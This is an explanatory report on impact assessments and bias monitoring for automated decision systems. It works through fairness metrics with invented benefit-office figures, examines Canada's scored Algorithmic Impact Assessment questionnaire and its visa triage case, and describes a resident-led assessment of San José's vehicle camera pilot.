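# Impact assessments and bias monitoring for AI systems that grow in capability

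## What impact assessments and bias monitoring are, and why they are staged

An impact assessment is a structured written inquiry into whom a system may affect, how badly, and what the people responsible will do about it. The practice began in American environmental law around 1970. In recent years governments, scholars and campaigners have applied it to software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. A bias audit is narrower. It measures how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups at one point in time. Bias monitoring repeats this kind of measurement while the system is in use and includes a rule for when to act. Under staged (or phased) oversight, duties increase as a project advances, its stakes rise, legal dates arrive or the system becomes more capable.

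Suppose a city benefits office plans to buy software that reads every new claim for housing support and flags the doubtful ones for an investigator. The office pays unflagged claims at once, while a household whose claim is flagged has to wait, perhaps for weeks. The company that builds the software is the developer (EU law calls it the provider), and the office, which uses it on people, is the deployer.

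An impact assessment is a document that officials write before signing the contract for the software. It records who claims housing support, what a family loses while it waits, whether people who fill in the form in a second language will make more harmless mistakes, who hears appeals, and what the office will change if the findings are bad. In a bias audit, a statistician compares how often the software flags correct claims from two groups, such as citizens and recent migrants, three months after launch and reports the gap. The office is doing bias monitoring if it repeats this comparison every month and has committed to suspending the software once the gap passes four percentage points. That threshold is a trigger, a measured value that starts a new duty. A trigger can also be an event, such as the arrival of a new version of the model.

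People often mistake auditing, the narrower and better developed practice, for impact assessment. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) credits this observation to the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, two British organisations. An auditor can find equal error rates in the benefits office and never learn that a three-week wait gets a family evicted. Auditing is still needed, because an official can describe that risk in detail without knowing whom the software flags.

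### Where the impact assessment comes from

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to publish the result as an environmental impact statement. The act also covers private projects that need federal money or a federal permit, so companies have been doing impact assessments for as long as governments have, as Selbst (2021) points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. The core of the method is a comparison between the world with the project and the world without it. For example, an assessor estimates the pollutants in a river with and without a factory, and the difference is the impact.

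Separate forms of impact assessment developed for privacy, human rights, city budgets and data protection. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared several of them and found large differences in who judges the result. In environmental assessment, one body builds the project and another judges its impact. An agency that writes a privacy impact assessment vouches for its own work, and a company that orders a human rights assessment chooses which findings to act on. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation falls between these approaches. An organisation that finds a high risk must consult its data protection authority, but the public has no right to see the assessment.

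Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) adapted the impact assessment to public agencies' automated decisions in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal for the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute. Most of the work would come before purchase, when an agency can still decide not to buy. The agency would publish its own definition of an "automated decision system", then disclose the purpose, reach and timetable of each system it has or wants. It would assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and set out how outside researchers could examine it after launch. The public would comment, and anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could take the matter to an oversight body or a court. Reisman and colleagues included this step because an agency might otherwise complete the assessment and then ignore it. Agencies would renew the assessment on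 a schedule, for example every two years, with a lighter update where little had changed.

The definition comes first because it determines which systems go unassessed. A broad definition would require an office to assess its spell-checker, while a narrow one could exclude the software that allocates school places. The assessment should also cover the people who use the software. In the benefits office, that would include the investigators, since bias can enter when an official interprets a flag as easily as when a programmer chooses the data.

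### Four senses of "staged"

Writers on AI oversight use "staged" for at least four arrangements, which laws and company policies often combine.

The most familiar kind of staging follows the project, with duties before purchase, before launch, during use and after a major change. Watkins and colleagues explain why the timing matters. Before launch, officials can only predict effects from test results and the record of similar systems. After launch, they can interview claimants and count errors, but they must then work out what would have happened without the software. Some effects become visible only after launch, and these may well need the most attention because nobody was equipped to predict them. The early paperwork is still useful at that point, because an investigator who wants to know why the software flags migrants will need a record of its designers' choices.

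Oversight can also depend on a system's impact level, meaning how much damage it could do. An office would fill in a short form for software that sorts its post, but would need outside review for software that withholds payments. Canada's federal government works this way, using a questionnaire score to place each system in a tier.

A legal timetable stages duties by date. A legislature may phase in a statute, so that public bodies must comply a year before companies, or it may require an audit every year whether or not anything has changed. Dates are easy to enforce, but they are set without regard to events, such as a developer replacing the model the week after an audit.

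Staging by capability ties duties to what a system can do in tests. It matters most for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which people can put to many uses the developer did not choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer commits to add safeguards or stop. The benefits office would need something similar if its supplier replaced a simple scoring formula with a language model that could also question claimants and draft decisions, because the old assessment would no longer describe the product.

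### Collingridge's dilemma and the case for repeated checks

The timing problem behind all four arrangements is called the dilemma of control. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that by the time those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

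Before the benefits office buys the software, changing it takes a few meetings, but nobody yet knows whom it will flag. Two years later the error figures are clear, but the software is harder to change because the office has let half its claims staff go, the supplier holds the records in its own format, and other departments have built their procedures around the flags.

Collingridge did not regard this as hopeless. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. Later writers often reduce his remedies to monitoring, continually searching for error, and preferring decisions that people can correct. Genus and Stirling argue that the literature on responsible innovation undervalues his other strategies, such as keeping options open and choosing technology that still performs tolerably when someone has made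 a mistake.

Those remedies support repeated checks. An office that assesses a system only before launch does so when it knows least, while one that waits two years for a thorough audit measures well but can change little. Checking at several points lets the office learn while changes are still practical, but only if it keeps the means to make them, such as a contract it can leave, staff who can still process claims by hand, and a launch that begins in one district. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and power is arguably the one a deployer can do most about. Repeated checks also catch drift, a change over time in the people, the data or the model that alters how the system performs, which can make a correct assessment wrong within months even if nobody made a bad decision.

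The severity of the dilemma is open to dispute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, draws on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation to argue that the dilemma is real but seldom prevents effective regulation. Many new technologies cause harm through old mechanisms, such as known pollutants, so regulators can foresee the risk. The risks of civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse in advance, but competent organisations using layers of redundant safety equipment have kept the harm low. The difficult cases, according to the article, are risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation and risks from technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities.

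The benefits office can foresee that a false accusation will delay the rent, and can plan for it from the first day. But it cannot know before launch whether investigators will come to treat the software's flags as hints or as verdicts, because that depends on their behaviour. The effects of general-purpose models are harder to predict. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects these models to the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

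### What a bias audit measures

A check that the office plans to repeat needs a metric, and the choice of metric can decide the result. The invented figures below describe one month of claims from two groups of equal size. A "wrong" claim is one that the claimant was not entitled to make.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 100 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 900 | 800 |
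| Wrong claims that the software flags | 55 | 120 |
| Correct claims that the software flags | 45 | 80 |
| All flagged claims | 100 | 200 |

From these counts an auditor can compute the common measures:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | wrong claims ÷ all claims | 10% | 20% |
| Selection rate | flagged claims ÷ all claims | 10% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
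| False positive rate | correct claims flagged ÷ correct claims | 5% | 10% |
| False positive share | correct claims flagged ÷ all claims | 4.5% | 8% |
| False discovery rate | correct claims flagged ÷ flagged claims | 45% | 40% |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is among a group of claimants, whereas the other measures describe what the software does to them. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks, flags or passes. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

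The rule suits hiring, where people want to be selected, but it needs care with benefit claims, where a flag is a burden. Counting flags as selections gives a ratio of 0.50, far below the threshold, even though the group with the lower rate fares better. The software clears 90% of Group A and 80% of Group B, so counting clearances instead gives a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89, and the same software in the same month satisfies the rule. An office that has not written down beforehand which outcome counts can report either figure.

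The three error measures all count the correct claims that the software flags, but each divides that count by a different total. The false positive rate is the probability that the software flags an honest claimant, which is 5% in Group A and 10% in Group B. The false positive share divides the same errors by everybody in the group, honest or not, so it equals the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. For Group B that is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. The choice of measure can determine whether a trigger suspends the software. If the limit on the gap between groups is four percentage points, the software is suspended when the trigger uses false positive rates, which differ by five points, but keeps running when it uses false positive shares, which differ by three and a half.

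The false discovery rate is the share of flagged files that an investigator finds to be correct claims. It is 45% for Group A and 40% for Group B, so Group A is worse off on this measure. When base rates differ between groups, software that flags at least one correct claim cannot equalise the selection rate, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate all at once. This conflict applies directly to systems such as Amsterdam's welfare fraud model.

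Much of the research on fairness starts from one of two criteria. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes them as statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, and equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal rates of correct detection. The software in the table fails statistical parity because it flags twice as large a share of Group B as of Group A. It fails equalized odds because it catches 55% of the wrong claims in Group A and 60% in Group B.

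Real offices rarely have such complete figures. An office learns which claims were wrong by investigating them, so if it investigates only flagged claims, it doesn't know how many wrong claims went unflagged. It then has to guess the base rate, and therefore the false positive rate, unless it also checks a random sample of the claims it cleared.

Small groups can also trigger false alarms. Suppose a third group submits 40 claims in the month, of which 32 are correct. Each false accusation raises its false positive rate by about three points, so two chance errors can push the gap past a four-point trigger. Ferrara found that standard measures often report violations in small groups that are essentially noise, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes instead a statistical test suited to the group's size, with a range of results treated as inconclusive. The monitoring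 rule therefore needs to let the office collect more months of data when a result is inconclusive, before it decides whether to act.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues base their criticism of impact assessments on the gap between what is measured and what happens to people, which exists even when the measure is well chosen. They use "harms" for what people live through and "impacts" for the measurable proxies that an assessor and an overseer agree to use. Environmental assessors, for example, record changes to water, soil and air, while the harm is illness or inedible crops. In the benefits office, the false positive rate is an impact and the eviction is a harm. An organisation that judges its own assessment can choose proxies that suit it, and the people who suffer most are the least likely to have a say in the choice.

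In their starkest example, from 2018, Facebook had the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The consultants followed the United Nations guidelines faithfully and found effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Critics accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report left out the refugee crisis and mentioned genocide twice, once when describing action Facebook had taken and once when describing help it could give victims. The assessment did have some effect. Facebook removed accounts and pages linked to Myanmar's military, though public pressure also pushed it to do so, and the two influences are hard to separate.

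On this view, such an assessment lacks a forum, meaning a body with the power to order changes or provide a remedy. Metcalf and colleagues expect that without one, companies will define for themselves what the law requires of them, a process that the scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call "legal endogeneity". Regulators and courts arguably need proxies too, since neither can act on suffering in general, and Metcalf and colleagues accept that impacts are always constructed. They want the construction to stay as close as possible to the harm, with the people affected taking part in it. This is difficult, and Watkins and colleagues, the same five researchers, warn that public participation can turn into a performance of caring.

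Selbst focuses on the institutions that carry out the assessments. Only the developer knows which data it rejected and which versions it tried, so a rule requiring an assessment has to give the firm some discretion over how to do it. He expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to shape how firms use that discretion. For instance, a company lawyer would rather not have a record on file that a fairer version existed but cost too much.

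Selbst still sees some use in an assessment law. He says it has two aims, which are to make developers think about harm early and to leave a record from which courts and policymakers can learn. He thinks the first will be hard to achieve in the short term, and expects it mainly from firms that feel a social obligation beyond compliance. The second is more modest and more likely to be achieved, because people can learn something even from patchy documents if many firms produce them. In a US hiring discrimination case, for example, the outcome may depend on whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory model, and a judge cannot tell unless somebody wrote down the alternatives. Selbst thinks independent assessors would not solve the problem either, since they would depend on the industry for their business.

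Selbst confines his argument to private firms and leaves public agencies for separate treatment. A benefits office has no profit to protect, but it has a budget and a reputation, and it usually buys from a firm that has all the incentives he describes, so a weaker form of the doubt probably applies to it too. In practice, Metcalf and colleagues would put the effort into a body that can order changes, whereas Selbst would accept a regime that mainly produces information as a step towards firmer rules.

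### What would show that an assessment worked

In 2021 Watkins and colleagues found too little empirical evidence to say how, or whether, algorithmic impact assessments would become effective. They also stressed that an assessment by itself does not reduce the harm it identifies. A completed form therefore shows little more than compliance. After half a century of environmental assessments, there is still no agreement on how well they work. Reisman and colleagues cite the view that the American environmental assessment law made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and better informed the public, while *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that such assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance and have often degraded into procedure. Both could be true, since an agency may gradually adopt environmental values even if no single assessment changes a project.

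A changed design is the easiest sign to look for. The benefits office would have to show that the software differed before and after the assessment, e.g. that the developer removed a question that confused second-language speakers and the gap in false positive rates then narrowed. It would also have to show that the assessment prompted the change, because developers constantly revise their products and an assessor can claim credit for a revision the developer would have made anyway.

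A stopped project is more dramatic evidence, but it is just as hard to tell what caused the outcome. In 2018 New Orleans let its contract with the data company Palantir expire after reporters revealed a secret predictive policing partnership with the city's police. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment beforehand would have led to more rigorous review and possibly rejection. That is plausible, but journalists exposed the system, so the episode is little evidence of how assessments perform. Stopping a project can also make matters worse, for example if an office cancels its software and investigators working by hand accuse more honest claimants than the software would have.

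Assessments and monitoring should be judged by whether they reduce harm, and proving that they do requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. The closest early example comes from an audit. The Gender Shades project, led by Joy Buolamwini, showed that commercial face recognition systems were least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared the audited systems with others and, as Metcalf and colleagues report, found significantly less bias in the audited ones. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study would be. Still, the auditors were outsiders who published their findings, which puts a different kind of pressure on companies than an internal assessment does, and a lower error rate on a test is an impact but doesn't show that harm was avoided. A similar study of benefits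 software would compare cities that assessed and monitored it with cities that only bought it, and would count rent arrears and evictions as well as the software's flags.

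## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated government decisions

Canadian federal departments must score an automated system before they use it on anyone, and the score determines many of their other duties. The rule comes from the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. It was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for departments. The directive binds only the government. Canada has no comprehensive federal AI law because Bill C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada.

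The directive applies to any technology, whether or not it uses AI, that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of institutions covered at about 97 and gives examples of which systems are in scope. These include a program that ranks applications by complexity, using criteria it has derived itself, and a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer. Programs that sort applications by age and province are out of scope, as are chatbots that direct the public to a web page. A pilot is covered as soon as its results affect real people. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own legislation. National security systems are also exempt, although the government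 asks departments to follow as much of the directive as secrecy permits.

### From answers to an impact level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 106 questions. The 65 risk questions raise a project's score. The other 41 cover mitigation, or what the department has done to reduce the risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
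|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, as well as how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can undo it. They carry slightly fewer points than the questions about data. A project with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is only Level II, so severe harm alone can't put a project in the upper levels. This case is unlikely in practice because real projects collect points in several areas.

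A system's impact level depends on the percentage of risk points it scores. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). The raw risk score is reduced by 15% before the level is set, but only if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.

Suppose a department is planning software to assess disability benefit claims, and the department's answers add up to 90 of the 169 risk points. That is 53%, which puts the project at Level III. With 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79%), the project stays at Level III. One more mitigation point (62, or 81%) earns the 15% reduction, which lowers the risk score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the project down to Level II.

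### What each level requires

The table follows the directive's text of April 2023. The government amended the directive again in June 2025.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision |
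| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plan for outages | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At 53%, the disability software would need approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, and a human would have to make every final decision. At 45%, these rules would require neither, so the software could decide claims by itself. The peer review requirement would stay the same.

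The reduction gives officials a reason to build safeguards while they can still change the design. But it applies in full once a project reaches 62 mitigation points and not at all below that, so a team that climbs from 40 points to 60 gains nothing, nor does a team that goes on from 62 to 77. A team at 58 has a reason to look for the four easiest points. Consultation is worth only ten points, so a department that consulted nobody could still qualify with 62 of the remaining 67. Some points also reward things that the directive requires anyway, such as a process for challenging decisions. And safeguards that make a mistake less likely don't make it less serious, since a disabled person who wrongly loses a benefit loses the same amount at either level. However, no project can drop more than one level, and a project with a raw score between about 59% and 75% stays at Level III whatever its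 mitigation score.

Some duties apply at every level. Before launch, a department must have a process for testing its data and model for unintended bias. After launch, it must monitor outcomes on a schedule, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system meets its aims. At Level II and above, it must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's standard study of how a project may affect people differently depending on factors such as sex, age, disability or race.

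The 2023 text doesn't name a fairness measure or set the size of the gap between groups at which a department must act. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, doesn't either, although it would require departments to correct problems found through monitoring or complaints. Two departments could therefore monitor different error rates, tolerate different gaps and both comply. Canada requires departments to reassess a system that changes, but lets each department decide how much measured bias requires action.

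### Assessments before launch and after changes

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase so the team knows which requirements to plan for. The department repeats it before launch to check that the answers match the system the team built, and publishes this version on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. It then reviews the assessment on a schedule it chooses. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, operate in fast-changing conditions or are rated Level III or IV.

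When officials don't know an answer at the design stage, the Secretariat instructs them to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it makes a project with unknown risks look safer. If the disability team did not yet know the answers to risk questions worth six of its 90 points, it would score 84, or 49.7%, and start at Level II without any mitigation. A more cautious rule would give unknown risks the highest score until the team knew the answers.

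The second assessment ought to correct such errors, and peer review provides another check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks reviewers to begin by comparing the answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If the assessment needs updating, they should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. But a Level I project doesn't need peer review, so if unknown answers have kept a project at Level I, no outside expert has to look at it.

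After launch, a department needs a new assessment if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies the system to a different population or uses it for another service. This is the closest the directive comes to staging by capability. An office that replaced a simple scoring formula with a language model, as in the housing support example, would have to fill in the questionnaire again. Routine maintenance, security patches and retraining that doesn't significantly affect the system's capabilities require no new assessment. The exemption for retraining saves a lot of paperwork, but a model retrained on last quarter's cases may have the same capabilities as before and still make more mistakes about one group. The department would find those mistakes only through its own monitoring.

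### The visitor visa triage model

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from people abroad. The department published its impact assessment of the model in January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal. The assessment rated the model Level II.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses the assessment together with the peer review. The model sorts applications into tiers by complexity. It also automatically finds some applicants eligible, but officers must still check whether those applicants are admissible to Canada, and can reconsider their eligibility if they find a reason to. Only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on every one. The department doesn't show them the triage rules or the model's analysis, to avoid influencing their judgement. An officer might still infer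 something when a file arrives without an automatic finding of eligibility.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. It praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree, which is a series of branching yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. Refusals were a small minority of the cases, so the developers had under-sampled the data, leaving out some of the common cases so that the model could learn from the rare ones. The reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, such as neural networks, but the department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

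The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months and recommended that the department monitor the settings used each time. At that rate, the department would have trained about twelve new models in the three years after it published the assessment. The current guidance would have required a new assessment only if retraining significantly changed what the model could do. Quarterly retraining helps a model keep up with drift, but the results of a bias test done before launch soon apply to a model no longer in use.

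The peer review mainly covered the modelling, and much less how officers reach decisions. It is therefore good evidence that the model was competently built, but weaker evidence that Level II was the right level. The assessment rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the model only sorts and approves applications and that its use is consistent with the law. It reported testing for gender bias but, as Das and colleagues point out, contained little on nationality or wealth, which applicants see as central. Many of the supporting documents are not public, so outsiders can't check the tests.

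### What applicants' posts can show

To compare this official account with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration in September 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic into 42 clusters. Only three clusters, with about 5% of the posts (roughly 160), dealt specifically with visitor visas, and the researchers then read those posts closely.

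In one cluster, people tried to work out why officers had refused an application and how to strengthen the next one. One poster said a friend with a layover of about four hours in Canada had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay and received a refusal citing insufficient funds. In another cluster, people compared waiting times, and one wrote that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents there for the birth in November and was afraid that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. The third cluster was about when and how to apply, including whether a US visa would speed up the process.

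These accounts describe a harm that the official assessment largely missed. The department treated a refusal as reversible because the applicant can apply again, but a new application can't make up for a missed birth or wedding. The posts also show that applicants can have no idea how their cases were decided even when the model's reviewers find it easy to explain. Das and colleagues call this an "epistemic asymmetry". They add that triage may widen the difference in waiting times, because it most speeds up routine applications, whose applicants already had the least to worry about.

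The posts can't show that the model caused any of this. An officer wrote every refusal, and applicants don't know which tier the model put them in. Long waits may come from the number of applications, staff shortages or security checks. The posts also don't show how common these experiences are, since people with a quick approval have less reason to write, and deleted posts were missing from the data. The researchers don't treat the posts as representative of public opinion. Testing whether the model delayed some applicants would require waiting times by nationality and tier, before and after its introduction. The department would be the obvious source.

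A question about what applicants lose while they wait would be a useful addition to the questionnaire. Officials can ask applicants directly or let affected people lead the inquiry, as residents in San José and staff at a streaming company have done.

### How many assessments departments have published

Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that they had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board replied that more would follow. By December 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, put the total at 22 in August 2024.

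At least two more assessments have since appeared on the Open Government Portal. The border agency released one on a remote reporting program in November 2024, and the immigration department released one on facial recognition for passports in August 2025. That makes at least 24, assuming no department withdrew one. Departments also update their entries after release. The border agency changed its entry in February 2026, though the date alone doesn't show whether it reassessed the program or corrected a file.

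Twenty-four is a small number compared with the 409 systems in the government's AI register. The government published the register in November 2025 as an early version for public comment, and compiled it from existing sources such as impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to Parliament, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems, which belong to 42 organisations, and found that 44% were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production.

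The gap between 24 and 409, or even between 24 and 160, doesn't measure how many systems violate the directive. The register includes tools for weather prediction, legal research and transcription, which may have nothing to do with a decision about a person. It also includes systems at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive doesn't cover, and some systems may predate April 2020. Departments use 86% of the listed systems internally, but an internal tool that helps an officer assess a visa application is still in scope. The comparison can also miss violations, because the directive covers simple rule-based software that nobody would put in an AI register, and the register covers only 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations.

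To calculate a compliance rate, an outsider would need to know which systems fall under the directive. The register fields that Das and colleagues describe in their study include each system's purpose, users, developer and data, but not its impact level or whether the directive applies. They also found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or when they should overrule it, and that many don't mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classification where errors are inevitable. They studied what departments wrote, so they can't show that the training or checks are missing in practice.

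There is even less evidence about late publication. A department is supposed to publish its final assessment before launch. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Secretariat listed the timing of publication among the directive's challenges and risks. But there appears to be no public tally of how many assessments came out late, or by how many months. The portal shows when a department released an assessment, but measuring the delay also requires the date the system first affected a real person, which may have been during a pilot.

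### The Treasury Board's reviews and amendments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has answered its critics mainly by revising the rules. The directive provides for a review every two years, and the government amended it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. For the 2023 amendments, officials consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, unions and civil society organisations. They widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanations and peer review. They also added questions about the reasons for automating a decision and the effects on people with disabilities. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version.

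An early criticism was that a questionnaire is a weak way to evaluate a system and that its score leaves room for interpretation. In June 2025 the government added more detailed questions and more space for explaining impacts and safeguards. This only partly meets the objection, since Das and colleagues counted just nine of the 65 risk questions that call for a long written answer. Two Secretariat officials, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, argue that it also matters who fills in the form. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, they say that IT departments often handled the early assessments and that the quality improves when lawyers and subject specialists take part. Hall credits this approach with improving the immigration department's assessments. That is plausible, but the claim comes from people who run the scheme.

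Besides new questions, the 2024 draft proposed that, for Level I and II systems, staff take part in quality checks and be able to overrule the system, and that an assistant deputy minister approve the launch. Moving a system from Level III to Level II would therefore spare a department fewer requirements than under the 2023 text. Departments would also have to log complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system, and use these records to correct problems. However, the draft omitted the existing duty to release government-owned source code. The government describes the final amendments of June 2025 much like the draft's main proposals, saying they strengthen transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. According to *SCITUS*, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

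In May 2026 the questionnaire still had its scoring problems, the 80% cut-off and the instruction to choose the lowest score for an unknown answer. Departments still assess their own projects and choose their own reviewers, although the Secretariat has issued rules on conflicts of interest. Canada has a body that could act as the forum Metcalf and colleagues found missing from the Myanmar assessment, since the Secretariat oversees compliance and the Treasury Board must approve Level IV systems. Under the 2024 draft, each department would also send the Secretariat a summary, before launching a system, of how the system is fair and meets the directive, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly overview of departments' reports. If that overview listed every system in scope with its launch date, outsiders could count the missing and late assessments.

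## Assessments by residents in San José and by staff at a streaming company

Canadian officials answer the questionnaire about their own projects and can finish it without speaking to anyone the system will affect. In San José, a Californian city of almost a million people, a research institute asked residents in 2024 about the cameras the city was testing on its vehicles. A large audio-streaming company had its own teams assess the software they had built.

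### The San José camera pilot

In July 2023 the San José city council told staff to find out whether object detection software, which identifies particular things in camera images, could automate enforcement of the city's 72-hour parking limit. Staff mounted cameras on a city vehicle that drove periodically through one council district, and four vendors tested their software on the footage. The software was learning to spot potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that it was also learning to spot tents and vehicles that people lived in.

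San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* set rules for the footage. Nobody could use it to identify an individual or investigate immigration status, and staff had to delete or blur identifying details within a month. The police would not watch the cameras but could ask for stored footage. The authorised uses, as updated in April 2024, include parking violations and abandoned vehicles but don't mention tents or lived-in vehicles. A lived-in van can look abandoned from a passing car, so the list left unclear what would happen to people living in one.

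The city's digital privacy office was already working with Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, a research group that began in May 2023 to develop assessments led by the people affected. The lab refined its method in San José and two other pilots, and later published it as the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026). Each community group attends a 90-minute introduction to AI, then a second session with a short presentation of the system and an hour's discussion of what people hope for and fear from it. The organisers then write a report and, ideally, publish it.

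Many residents feared that the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles rather than help them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also talked about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, and questioned whether the city was doing enough to prevent displacement. A bias audit could not have addressed these concerns, because if the city meant to fine or tow, a detector that made no mistakes would only find more people to penalise.

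The lab spoke mainly with people working for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations that represent homeless people. The residents with the most to lose therefore seem to have taken part largely through representatives.

The lab's other two pilots concerned support for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and a commercial wellness product in San Francisco. Participants in these pilots warned that a system could retraumatise survivors or make users dependent on a chatbot. Data & Society concludes that people without technical expertise can foresee harms that technical audits alone would miss. The lab is judging its own method, but the San José discussions support this conclusion.

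### Why the city narrowed the pilot

While the assessment was under way, the Guardian broke the story on its front page. Its reporter, Todd Feathers, called the project the first of its kind in the country, and a campaign group in Oakland called it dystopian. City staff said they would reassess the pilot. They then shifted their focus from lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

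Young and Kneese give the newspaper most of the credit. Its article raised many of the same concerns as the residents but was better at getting the city to respond. Their judgement is believable because they were writing about their own lab's assessment and had reason to credit that assessment instead. The residents may still have influenced what the city did next, because staff who needed a safer purpose for the cameras already had one on record.

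The software's performance may also explain why the city removed encampment detection. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the city's results. The software was 97% accurate for potholes, 88% for trash and debris, 70% for recreational vehicles and 12.5% for lived-in vehicles. It also couldn't reliably enforce the 72-hour limit, because it lost track of vehicles that had moved slightly. The city attributed the removal to "capacity limitations and privacy concerns". It published its status report in April 2025, about a year after the controversy, so it is hard to tell how much staff knew about these failures when they made the decision.

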